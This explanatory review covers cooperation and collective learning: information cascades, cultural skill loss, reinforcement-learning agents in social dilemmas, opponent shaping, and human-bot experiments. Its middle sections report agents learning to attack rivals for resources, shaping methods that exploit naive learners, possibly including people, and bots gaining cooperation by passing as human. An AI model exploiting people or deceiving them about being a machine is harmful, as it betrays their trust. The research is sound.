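The first diner follows her hint. The second diner also follows his own hint, which either matches hers or leaves the evidence tied. Their choices therefore reveal both hints. If they choose the same restaurant, the third diner knows of two hints for it and has at most one against it, so she copies them whatever her own hint is. The fourth diner learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position she was, as is every diner after him. If the first two diners choose differently, their hints cancel out and the third diner follows her own, as the first did.

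The first two diners are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise the process starts again. The chance that a cascade leads to the wrong restaurant is therefore

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

After ten diners, a cascade has started 98% of the time. More diners don't make it more accurate, so even with a thousand, there is a one-in-five chance that most will eat at the wrong place. If 101 diners instead wrote their hints on a board and followed the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

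Each copier is still making the best choice available. A diner whose hint contradicts the first two choices would be wrong two times in three if she followed it. But following it would give everyone behind her new evidence, a public good she could provide only by accepting a worse meal on average.

A cascade can involve thousands of people and still depend on only two hints. If a newspaper publishes one more hint pointing the other way, the next diner whose own hint agrees with the newspaper faces a tie and breaks away from the crowd. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, list fragile mass behaviour and a complete halt to learning among the effects of learning by watching others.

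Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997. Students had to guess which of two urns was in use, one with two light balls and one dark ball or one with two dark balls and one light ball. Each student in turn drew a ball privately and announced a guess, and was paid if it was right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made one possible. Lightle and colleagues note that a sizeable minority of sequences in such experiments lead to the wrong answer. They add that a long sequence should eventually return to the right answer because people make errors in weighing evidence, and someone who wrongly trusts their own draw over the earlier guesses reveals that draw to everyone else.

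Incentives also affect how much people follow each other. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and found substantial cascades when they rewarded participants for conforming. When they paid participants according to whether the majority was right, participants relied more on their own draws, because an honest guess helped everyone, including the person making it.

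People can also lose information by adjusting their estimates towards each other's, even without copying them. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the length of a border, five times in a row. Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their average estimate didn't become more accurate.

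The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that individuals' answers did improve. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 60, 90, 120 and 150, then change to 95, 100, 110 and 115 after seeing each other's answers. The average is 105 both times, but the typical error falls from 30 to 7.5. However, an outsider may mistake the narrower range for agreement between independent witnesses. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that even the average improved in networks where everyone had equal influence, because people who were further from the truth changed their answers more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group tended to follow that person's errors.

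### Copying instead of learning

The diners got their hints without effort, but gathering evidence often takes work or involves risk. Testing an unfamiliar mushroom takes time and can poison the tester. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers asked whether a population gains when some of its members leave the testing to others.

Suppose the right behaviour earns 10 points and the wrong one earns nothing. A learner spends 4 points to discover the right behaviour, and so always earns 6. A copier imitates a random member of the previous generation for free. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes all earlier knowledge wrong. If a share p of the population are copiers, the share q of copiers who are right averages out at

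q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + p × q],

because a copier is right if the environment has stayed the same and the person they copied was either a learner or a copier who was right.

| Copiers in the population | Copiers who are right | A copier earns | A learner earns | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 8.9 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 6 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 60% | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 31% | 3.1 | 6 | 3.2 |

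Copiers earn more than learners, and so become more common, until they make up five sixths of the population. By then everyone earns 6 points, the same as if nobody had ever copied. This result, known as Rogers' paradox, is odd because copying is supposed to be one reason humans have done so well. The population would do best with about half its members copying, but a learner could then gain 2.2 points by becoming a copier. A similar shortage of learners appears in the economic model of knowledge collapse, which a later section covers.

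In 1995 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that copying benefits a population if it also makes learning easier or more accurate. In 2007 Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed one way this could happen. Their "critical" learners copy first, and learn for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. If everyone in the example did this, they would all end up with the right behaviour and lose the 4 points only in the one generation in ten when the environment had changed, so they would earn 9.6 on average.

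This assumes that people can tell without effort whether a copied behaviour works. That is reasonable for a boat, where a leak is obvious, but much less so for a medical treatment or a pension plan. Copying also works better when people can choose what to copy. In a 2010 tournament inspired by Axelrod's, Luke Rendell and colleagues compared 104 learning strategies, and the winner learned almost entirely by copying. The other players mostly used the best behaviour they knew, so a copier saw behaviours that others had already filtered.

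### Losing skills

Rogers left out another advantage of copying, which is that each generation can improve on what it copies. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons flew home repeatedly. Whenever the researchers replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer, the new pair kept the route and went on to improve it. A group of healthy, capable animals can also lack this kind of knowledge. When people moved bighorn sheep to parts of the United States where the species had died out, the sheep didn't follow the fresh spring grass up the mountains as established herds do. Their descendants took decades to build up the skill.

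The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a population can lose skills simply because it is too small. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's inhabitants numbered about 4,000 and had a much smaller range of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but stopped doing both several thousand years ago.

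In Henrich's model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and occasionally a learner surpasses the original. With N learners, the population's skill changes in each generation by about

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. More learners mean more chances of a lucky improvement. Take a difficult skill with an α of 7 and a β of 1. A population of 200 loses about 1.1 points of skill per generation, while one of 2,000 gains about 1.2. The break-even point is about 615 people. For an easy skill with an α of 3, a dozen people are enough. A population that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours should therefore keep its simple skills and gradually lose the hard ones, even if everyone tries to learn from the best.

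The Tasmanian evidence is much weaker than the mathematics. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the islanders' tools suited their environment and way of life, so a smaller toolkit need not mean they had forgotten anything. People may have stopped fishing because getting other food was a better use of their time. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues objected that the archaeological record doesn't show the general link between population and complexity that the theory predicts. They also questioned the assumption that everyone can identify and copy the most skilled person. Results from more recent societies are also mixed. Michelle Kline and Boyd found more kinds of fishing tools on Pacific islands with larger populations, but other researchers have found that environmental risk predicts hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does.

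Experiments can at least test whether the mechanism works. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 people, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, make virtual arrowheads and virtual fishing nets, which were harder. Larger groups lost less of their skill, improved more and were more likely to keep both crafts going. But in 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had found no such advantage when people built paper aeroplanes after watching one, two or three others. Paper aeroplanes may be too easy to make for the effect to appear, which would be consistent with Henrich's model.

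Better connections don't always help either. In 2016 Derex and Boyd asked groups of six to develop remedies for an imaginary disease. The best remedies combined discoveries from two lines of research. When all members could see each other's work, they tended to copy the same early success and neglect the alternatives. Groups whose members had only partial contact explored more widely, and later combined what they had found. A 2018 model by Derex, Charles Perreault and Boyd suggests that subgroups need enough contact to combine their discoveries, but not so much that their discoveries are all the same.

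### Free riding and honest failure

Rogers' paradox is free riding in the strict sense. Copiers benefit from the effort that learners put into testing, but do no testing themselves. If everyone cared only about the group, they could agree that half of them should learn, perhaps by taking turns.

Cascades are a less clear case. A diner who copies benefits from the first two hints and adds nothing, but she isn't avoiding any work. In the model she can pass on her own hint only by choosing the restaurant she thinks is worse. People who care about each other could easily prevent a cascade by stating their evidence along with their choice, but they would first have to realise how little evidence the agreement is based on.

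Groups can fail at hidden profiles and lose skills without anyone being selfish. Lightle and colleagues paid all members of a group for the same outcome, and most groups still failed. Henrich's learners all do their best. Two people who are both trying can also do worse together than the better of them would alone. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes this in pairs whose members differed in how well they could judge what they saw, and distinguishes it from social loafing, in which people make less effort because they are in a group.

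In real organisations, some people also withhold information to protect their position, and rewards or penalties may change their behaviour. Such incentives are less likely to help people who don't know which of their facts the group is missing. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study in which making hidden-profile groups more accountable to an outside audience improved neither their exchange of information nor their decisions.

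## Learning machines, alone and among people, from 2017

Researchers wrote Axelrod's programs by hand and decided how nice or ruthless each one would be. Since 2017, many studies have instead given artificial agents only a measure of success and let them learn how to behave. When each agent learns to increase its own score, they tend to fail at the same games as people.

### How agents learn from rewards

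Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, to collect more total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

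In a common version called Q-learning, the agent estimates how much reward will follow from each action and corrects the estimate after every step. Suppose its estimate for picking an apple is 2. It picks the apple and receives 1 point, and its best option in the new situation has an estimate of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, picking the apple now appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward 4.6, the estimate rises to 2.26. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random in case another action is better.

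### Why selfish learners defect

Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At first both act at random, so cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. Both therefore come to defect more often. An agent that later tries cooperating against a defector gets 0 instead of 1 and soon gives it up.

To escape, an agent would have to learn that the other's behaviour depends on its own, which ordinary learning methods make hard. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), each agent treats the other as part of its environment, so the other's learning appears only as changes in that environment. If B stops cooperating because A exploited it, A earns fewer points, but nothing in A's learning method connects this loss with its earlier behaviour.

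Shared resources create another difficulty, because the gain from restraint comes late and goes to everyone. Suppose an apple left on a tree leads to six more apples later, which twelve agents share. The agent that leaves it can expect half an apple later, but could have a whole one now. An agent with the orchard to itself would get all six. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a single agent learned to harvest sustainably, so the task itself was not too hard to learn.

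### What the agents did when apples ran short

In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents move around a small grid and earn 1 point per apple. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to clear the way to the apples. The researchers trained the agents for 40 million steps under various conditions. The agents rarely fired when apples grew back quickly, but learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

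In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and the reward for a capture is higher if both are close by. The larger this bonus, the more often the wolves hunted together. Some pairs met before setting off, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues then matched agents that had learned to cooperate with agents that had learned to defect, and put their average scores into two-by-two tables. Both games could produce a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival in Gathering and hunting as a pair in Wolfpack are both difficult to learn. A payoff table leaves out this difficulty by representing both choices as equally easy to carry out.

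Agents that gave more weight to the future also defected more. In the game Gathering, this is probably because firing at a rival takes time now and benefits the agent later, when the rival is gone. In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, caring about the future makes cooperation worthwhile.

Perolat and colleagues studied larger groups of agents in a game set in an orchard, where apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby. A patch that agents have stripped bare stays bare until the game restarts. Agents can also fire at rivals, and a hit removes a rival for 25 steps. During the first 900 or so games, the agents learned to head for the apples and stopped firing, since it brought them no benefit. Then they harvested so efficiently that the apples ran out about halfway through each game. At the worst point, the agents gathered less than half of what they had gathered when they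 moved at random.

After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, because the agents had learned that firing at rivals left more apples for themselves. With some agents always out of the game, fewer were picking and the apples had time to grow back. The harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may be a powerful way to reach sustainable use, though their agents had mostly learned to reduce the number of competitors by force. When the researchers disabled the beam they used for this, harvesting was much less sustainable. When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it took over a territory, harvested it carefully and collected more than the others. The successful communities Ostrom studied also limited who could use a resource, but most users could help change the rules.

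These early agents started with no knowledge of the world, and those of Leibo and colleagues had neural networks with just two hidden layers of 32 units. Many agents in 2026 are language models whose training text includes plenty of writing about cooperation, but they can still fail to cooperate. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained two copies of a small language model, Google's Gemma 2, to maximise their own points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both learned to defect and averaged 1 point per round. The result suggests that training a small model to maximise its own points can override whatever it has learned about cooperation from text. It isn't evidence of how a commercial assistant would behave, since few assistants have had hundreds of rounds of training on one game.

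### Changing the rewards

One remedy is to make unequal results costly to the agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999. Each of N agents receives

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the agent's own points, rⱼ is another agent's points, and each sum covers all the others. The α term is a penalty for being behind, which the researchers loosely call envy. The β term is a penalty for being ahead, which they call guilt.

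In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator finishes 5 points ahead. If β is 0.5, guilt reduces its reward from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. It still does better to defect against a defector, so guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

In longer games, agents earn points at different times, so the researchers compared running totals that gradually fade. If the total fades by 5% per step and nobody else has eaten, the small penalties for eating one apple add up to about 20 times β. With a β of 0.05, the value that worked best, they would cancel the one point the apple was worth.

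Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. Ordinary agents failed to keep clearing it. In groups where all five had the guilt penalty, two regularly cleaned and the total harvest was large. Envy didn't help, because fining an idle agent doesn't teach it to clean.

The other game, Harvest, resembles Perolat and colleagues' orchard, except that an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Guilt helped only a little here, but a single agent with the envy penalty could keep the orchard going by fining those who took too much. The fines used up a huge share of the gains, as they did in laboratory groups that could punish but not talk.

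Delaying the penalties eliminated their benefit. They seem to work as an early warning, since they penalize an agent as soon as it overharvests, long before the trees are bare.

Rewarding every agent for the group's total would be simpler, but an agent may then do nothing and still receive reward for the work of others, and it becomes harder to tell which of its own actions helped. In realistic settings, agents also may not know the group's total.

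Inequity aversion also requires every agent to see everyone's recent rewards at each step. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with guilt are easy to exploit, so nearly all agents in the group must have it. That may be feasible when one company builds all the agents, but not when rivals build them.

### Learning how the other agent learns

Another remedy keeps the rewards selfish and gives each agent a better model of its partner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA, which they presented at a conference the following year. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the total reward agent 1 expects, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁ as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to increase

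V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that agent 2 is about to make to increase its own reward. Since that change depends partly on how agent 1 behaves, agent 1 can influence what agent 2 learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when both sides gain from it.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping and the other agent gains 3. Agent 1 helps with probability p if agent 2 has just helped, and with probability q if it hasn't. Each time agent 2 helps, it loses 1 point but raises its expected gain in the next round by 3 × (p − q), so it learns to help if p − q is more than one third. This is the same condition that limited forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat. A naive agent 1 treats agent 2's behaviour as fixed, so helping looks like a pure loss, and both p and q fall towards zero. A LOLA agent takes into account that a wider gap between p and q will make agent 2 more helpful.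 The gap is widest when p is 1 and q is 0, which is tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues ran the training 50 times with each kind of pair. Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat without being programmed to. LOLA also had the highest average score in a tournament against other learning methods.

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner whose payoffs are known and whose policy is known or can be estimated from its moves. It looks only one learning step ahead. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without adapting in return. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) explains that another successor, SOS, blends LOLA with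 a more stable method.

M-FOS, a method from 2022, looks further ahead by treating a long series of games as one larger game, in which each move is a whole policy and the opponent learns between moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this idea to language models and called their version ShapeLLM. An ordinary learner updates after every 20-round game, while the shaper updates only after five games and receives a running count of the outcomes in its prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper steered the learner into a pattern it could exploit. In the stag hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, it steered the pair towards results better for both.

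Two studies from 2026 used methods that need less information about the other agent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can adapt within a single game of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. The agents weren't told whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from the moves. They learned to cooperate with each other, but learned to defect when the researchers revealed the partner's identity or removed the fixed strategies.

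Weis and colleagues explain this in steps, which they also tested separately. A partner can extort an agent that adapts quickly by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. Other agents learn to do this. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. The method needs no assumption about how the other agent learns, but the researchers tested it only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

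Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a computer search to find a learning rule, DUOS, that relies only on an agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. When two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

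To check that DUOS was shaping its opponent, the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy throughout. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation must have depended on how DUOS's policy changed. DUOS had the highest total score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament despite losing six of its eight pairings, much as tit-for-tat won Axelrod's.

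| Method | What it must know about others | What it assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (2018) | Everyone's recent rewards | For guilt to work, nearly everyone has it |
| LOLA (2018) | Their payoffs, and their policy or an estimate of it | They are naive learners |
| M-FOS (2022) | Their policy, in simple games | They keep learning between games |
| ShapeLLM (2025) | Past moves | They keep learning between games |
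| Varied partners (2026) | Past moves | Nothing about how they learn, but training needs many kinds of partner |
| DUOS (2026) | Past moves | They resemble the partners it met in training |

Shaping has become less demanding, but much of the evidence still comes from two-player games with two choices. In the Coin Game, a small grid world with a similar dilemma, DUOS did no shaping and behaved like an ordinary learner. Lee and colleagues leave Harvest and Cleanup to future work. The two remedies also differ morally, because an agent with guilt may be exploited by others, while an agent that shapes its opponents may exploit anyone who adapts to it naively, which could include people.

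### Bots that help people coordinate

A machine can help a group of people without being clever. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis gave 4,000 people a colouring task in 230 networks, each with 20 positions. Every player chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Thirty networks had only people, and the other 200 each had 17 people and three bots.

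Groups can easily get stuck. If a player's three neighbours are green, orange and purple, she will match one of them whatever colour she chooses. Everyone may be making the best choice available, yet the group will fail unless somebody makes a move that looks like a mistake.

The bots usually picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, but some of them chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Bots worked best when they held central positions and chose at random 10% of the time, cutting the median time to a solution by 55.6%. They also reduced conflicts between people who weren't connected to a bot. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-machine social systems* that such bots helped even when participants knew they were playing with machines. They also describe bots that did harm in another coordination game. Those bots had learned from human behaviour but adapted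 too slowly, and the mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

Randomness helps with the colouring task because everyone wants the same result and a bad move is easy to reverse. In a prisoner's dilemma between tit-for-tat players, making 10% of moves at random would set off long runs of retaliation.

### Bots and people in social dilemmas

In 2019 Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had nearly 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma online. Some played with a person and others with a bot, and the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite. This design separated the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of believing that the partner was a person or a bot.

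Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real people did. The advantage disappeared once participants knew they were playing with a bot. Their bias against bots persisted throughout the game, even though the bot was cooperative. A designer could therefore get better results by deceiving people, and the researchers presented this as a trade-off between honesty and efficiency that society has to settle. But the experiment couldn't measure what would happen to trust if people learned that bots regularly posed as human, which weakens the case for deception even on grounds of efficiency.

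Studies of bots in larger groups have had mixed results. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe experiments in which a few hidden bots that always cooperated increased cooperation, and others in which they didn't. One bot that worked openly increased cooperation by suggesting that people connect with cooperators and cut their links to defectors. It helped people choose their partners rather than setting an example, and partner choice had already worked in groups without machines.

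People may also take advantage of a machine they expect to be cooperative. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported nine experiments in which people played one of five games with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but were less willing to return its cooperation, so distrust can't explain their behaviour. In 2025 Karpus and other colleagues found that people in the United States exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative humans, while people in Japan treated the two much the same.

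Treating a machine less generously may be reasonable if it gains nothing from points, but many AI agents act for a user who does gain or lose. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite evidence that people behave better towards a machine when another human benefits, so people may exploit an agent less if it makes its user visible.

In 2025, Fabian Dvorak and colleagues studied this situation by having 3,552 people play two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. When participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding, they were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and they coordinated less well. They didn't react this way when they were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT had decided. Many were also happy to let ChatGPT decide for them, especially if the other player wouldn't find out. Participants therefore had a reason to hide their own use of AI.

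Language models can also coordinate poorly with people. In a study published in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues had 195 people play repeated games with GPT-4, a model from 2023. In one of the games, two players each prefer a different meeting place but would rather meet than not, so the fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred place. It coordinated better with people when the researchers prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

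People can also have high expectations of language models. In a guessing game where players do best by working out how far ahead the others will reason, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes (2025) found that people more often chose the number that perfect reasoning leads to when they played against language models than when they played against other people. Some said they expected the models to reason well, and others said they expected them to cooperate. The models in all three studies are old by the standards of 2026. People's attitudes will probably change as they gain experience with AI agents, though perhaps more slowly than the models do.

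### Two plans for understanding collaboration

Experiments with learning agents take a lot of computation, and their results are hard to interpret. Barfuss and colleagues propose combining these experiments with complexity science, which studies how large patterns arise from many simple interactions. They replace each agent's noisy learning with equations for how the agents' policies change on average. Researchers can then map which starting points lead to cooperation and which to defection without running thousands of simulations.

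In their example, two agents can each contribute to a public good. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that their environment collapses. After a collapse, both lose 5 points per round until it recovers, which takes 100 rounds on average. With a discount factor below 0.7, the agents always learn to defect. Above 0.85, they always learn to cooperate, even though neither reciprocates. In between, the outcome depends on where they start.

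The agents' history can matter too. If the discount factor rises slowly while they learn, they switch from defection to cooperation at about 0.83, but if it then falls, they keep cooperating until about 0.7. Learning also slows down near a tipping point. In one case, two pairs of agents with almost identical starting points seemed settled for more than 200 steps before one pair moved to cooperation and the other to defection. A developer who stopped testing during those steps would have learned very little about how either pair would end up behaving.

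Such a small model may leave out what matters most. In this example, caring about the future leads to cooperation, but in Gathering it led to more aggression, because the delayed benefit came from removing a rival. Averaging out the randomness of learning is also risky, since that randomness greatly helped agents learn to cooperate in work that Barfuss and colleagues cite. They expect large systems to have similar tipping points, but acknowledge that this still needs systematic study.

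Freire and Verschure, who imagined the Mars colony Dusk, argue for building artificial collaborators to understand natural ones. To build a working machine, researchers have to specify how it perceives its partner, chooses an action and learns from the result, whereas a verbal theory can leave out any of these steps. They can also remove one part of the machine and see which abilities disappear, which they can't do with people.

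In 2020 Freire, Verschure and three colleagues tried this with a game in which two players each head for one of two rewards, and neither gets anything if both go for the same one. One reward is larger, so the fair solution is again to take turns. Their agents combined built-in reflexes for steering with reinforcement learning. Pairs of agents collected about as much as pairs of people and shared it about as evenly.

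But machines can match people's results without working the same way. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard learned to shoot each other, though someone who looked only at the total harvest might conclude that they had learned restraint. A model of human collaboration would be more convincing if it predicted how people behave in a situation its builders hadn't used to develop it, such as a version of the game in which neither player can see where the other is heading.

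## How established collaborations break down: the 2022 synthesis

Most of the experiments so far used strangers who met for an hour or learning agents that started untrained. These experiments are useful for studying how cooperation begins, but they can't explain why a band, a treaty or a religion fails after working for years.

The Strüngmann Forum's 2022 meeting took up that question. The organisers divided the researchers into four groups and asked the fourth when collaboration breaks down. They suggested that it consider several factors, including lost trust, the limits of human reason, garbled information and how fast news reaches everyone. The groups' reports appeared in 2025 in the Forum's *The Nature and Dynamics of Collaboration*.

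The fourth group, DeDeo and colleagues, argue in *How collaboration breaks down* (2025) that every breakdown, whatever its initial cause, happens through one of two failures. Either members want incompatible things (misaligned values), or they want compatible things but fail to coordinate their actions (misaligned actions).

Two friends who run a restaurant have misaligned values if one wants to win prizes and the other wants to serve cheap lunches to the neighbours. Even if they agree on what kind of restaurant they want, their actions can be misaligned, for example when both order fish and neither orders bread.

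In the causal diagram behind this idea, earlier causes lead to breakdown only through the two misalignments. Say the restaurant's rent doubles. The restaurant can survive if the owners agree to raise their prices and both do so. It is in trouble if one of them would rather close, or if they agree on new prices but one keeps charging existing customers the old prices.

The two kinds of misalignment also make each other worse. An owner who finds the restaurant out of bread for the third time may decide that her partner doesn't care, and start looking after her own interests. He notices, and puts even less effort into planning with her. A shared shopping list would have solved the problem in the first week, but by the third month they are also arguing about the restaurant's purpose.

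Fencing in Kenya's Greater Mara shows how this can happen on a larger scale. As Maasai herders received private titles to land they had shared, some fenced their plots. Each fence left less open grazing for the neighbours, who then had more reason to build their own, even if they would have preferred open land.

DeDeo and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. The table combines their cases with Verschure's summary of what went wrong in each.

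| Outcome | What happens | Main case | Source of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic collapse | The collaboration ends, often quickly | Hawaiian kapu system | Actions |
| Generative reboot | Members replace a failed arrangement with a new one | Kyoto Protocol to Paris Agreement | Values |
| Contested persistence | The collaboration continues despite lasting conflict | Kinship tax | Competing demands of family and market |
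| Sputter on launch | Members agree on a goal but never get properly started | Antibiotic resistance | Actions |

### Catastrophic collapse: Hawaii in 1819

Kapu was the system of sacred law that ordered Hawaiian life. It governed how close a commoner could come to a chief and when people could catch certain fish, which gave the fish time to recover. Men and women ate apart, and women could not eat pork, bananas or coconuts. People could be put to death for serious breaches.

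The system had been under strain since Captain Cook's ships arrived in 1778. Foreigners ignored the kapu and no god struck them down. Some Hawaiian women ate with sailors aboard the ships, and new diseases killed a large part of the population. But King Kamehameha I, who had united the islands, enforced the old rules until he died in May 1819.

His son Liholiho succeeded him and shared power with Kaʻahumanu, one of the late king's widows, who wanted the eating rules to end. About six months later, Liholiho sat and ate with the women at a feast in Kailua. The high priest Hewahewa supported him, and people across the islands began to burn the images of the gods and pull down the temples. The king's cousin Kekuaokalani fought for the old religion and died in battle that December. The first American missionaries didn't arrive until the following spring, so they could not have caused these events.

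Verschure describes this as a misalignment of actions that the elite engineered. Obeying the kapu was a little like hunting stag, since people had more reason to obey if they expected others to obey and to punish those who didn't. Everyone at the feast saw the king break the rule unpunished, and saw that the others had seen it too. Many Hawaiians kept honouring family gods in private, so the public system collapsed faster than the beliefs behind it.

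But the events could just as easily be described as a clash of values, since Kaʻahumanu and Kekuaokalani wanted incompatible things and were on opposite sides of a war. The Beatles, the other example of a catastrophic collapse, are easier to classify. By 1970 the four members disagreed about music, who should manage their business and how much of their lives to give to the band.

### Generative reboot: from Kyoto to Paris

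In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Each of these countries had its own binding target, but developing countries, including China and India, had none.

Governments negotiating the Kyoto Protocol disagreed about what was fair. Poorer countries argued that rich countries had caused most of global warming and should act first. Months before the negotiations ended, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound only the industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave.

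Governments had hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in 2009, but they failed to settle on binding targets. A small group of leaders instead wrote a short accord that let countries enter their own pledges. The full conference "took note" of the accord but didn't adopt it, and many people thought the effort was finished.

Six years later, negotiators in Paris turned the idea of voluntary pledges into a permanent system, which nearly every country joined. Each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Countries are legally bound to follow this procedure but not to reach their targets.

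The Paris Agreement worked around the unresolved argument about fairness by reducing what countries had to agree on. As a result, a country can choose a weak target, or miss a strong one, without penalty. The pledges still fall short of the agreement's own temperature goal, and global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026, while almost every other country has stayed. Whether this counts as a successful reboot depends on whether one measures membership or emissions.

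### Contested persistence: the kinship tax

In many low-income countries, relatives expect anyone who earns more to help with school fees, medicine and funerals. Economists call this a kinship tax. It works as insurance for people who have no other kind, but it also reduces what a worker keeps from an extra day's work. Verschure describes people caught between obligations to kin and the demands of a market economy.

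People in this position usually hide money rather than break with their families. Eliana Carranza and three colleagues studied this in 2022 among factory workers in Côte d'Ivoire, who earned more if they produced more. The researchers offered them savings accounts that blocked withdrawals for several months. When the account was private, 60% of workers accepted, compared with only 14% when relatives and friends could find out about it.

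Offering workers a private account raised their attendance by 10% and their earnings by 11%. Carranza and colleagues estimated that the pressure to share acted like a tax of 9% to 14% on income. The accounts eased the conflict over sharing without reducing what the workers gave their relatives.

A person who refuses to share can't expect help when she falls ill, so she has a good reason to stay in an arrangement she resents. It is unclear whether this counts as a breakdown. Families have long argued over money, and a collaboration that lasts for generations despite some grumbling and hidden savings may be normal.

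### Sputter on launch: antibiotic resistance

Each use of an antibiotic gives resistant bacteria an advantage, so the drugs' effectiveness is a common-pool resource. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945. Governments adopted a global action plan in 2015 and made declarations at the United Nations in 2016 and 2024. Hardly anyone opposes the goal of limiting resistance. A large study in *The Lancet* attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 directly to resistant infections.

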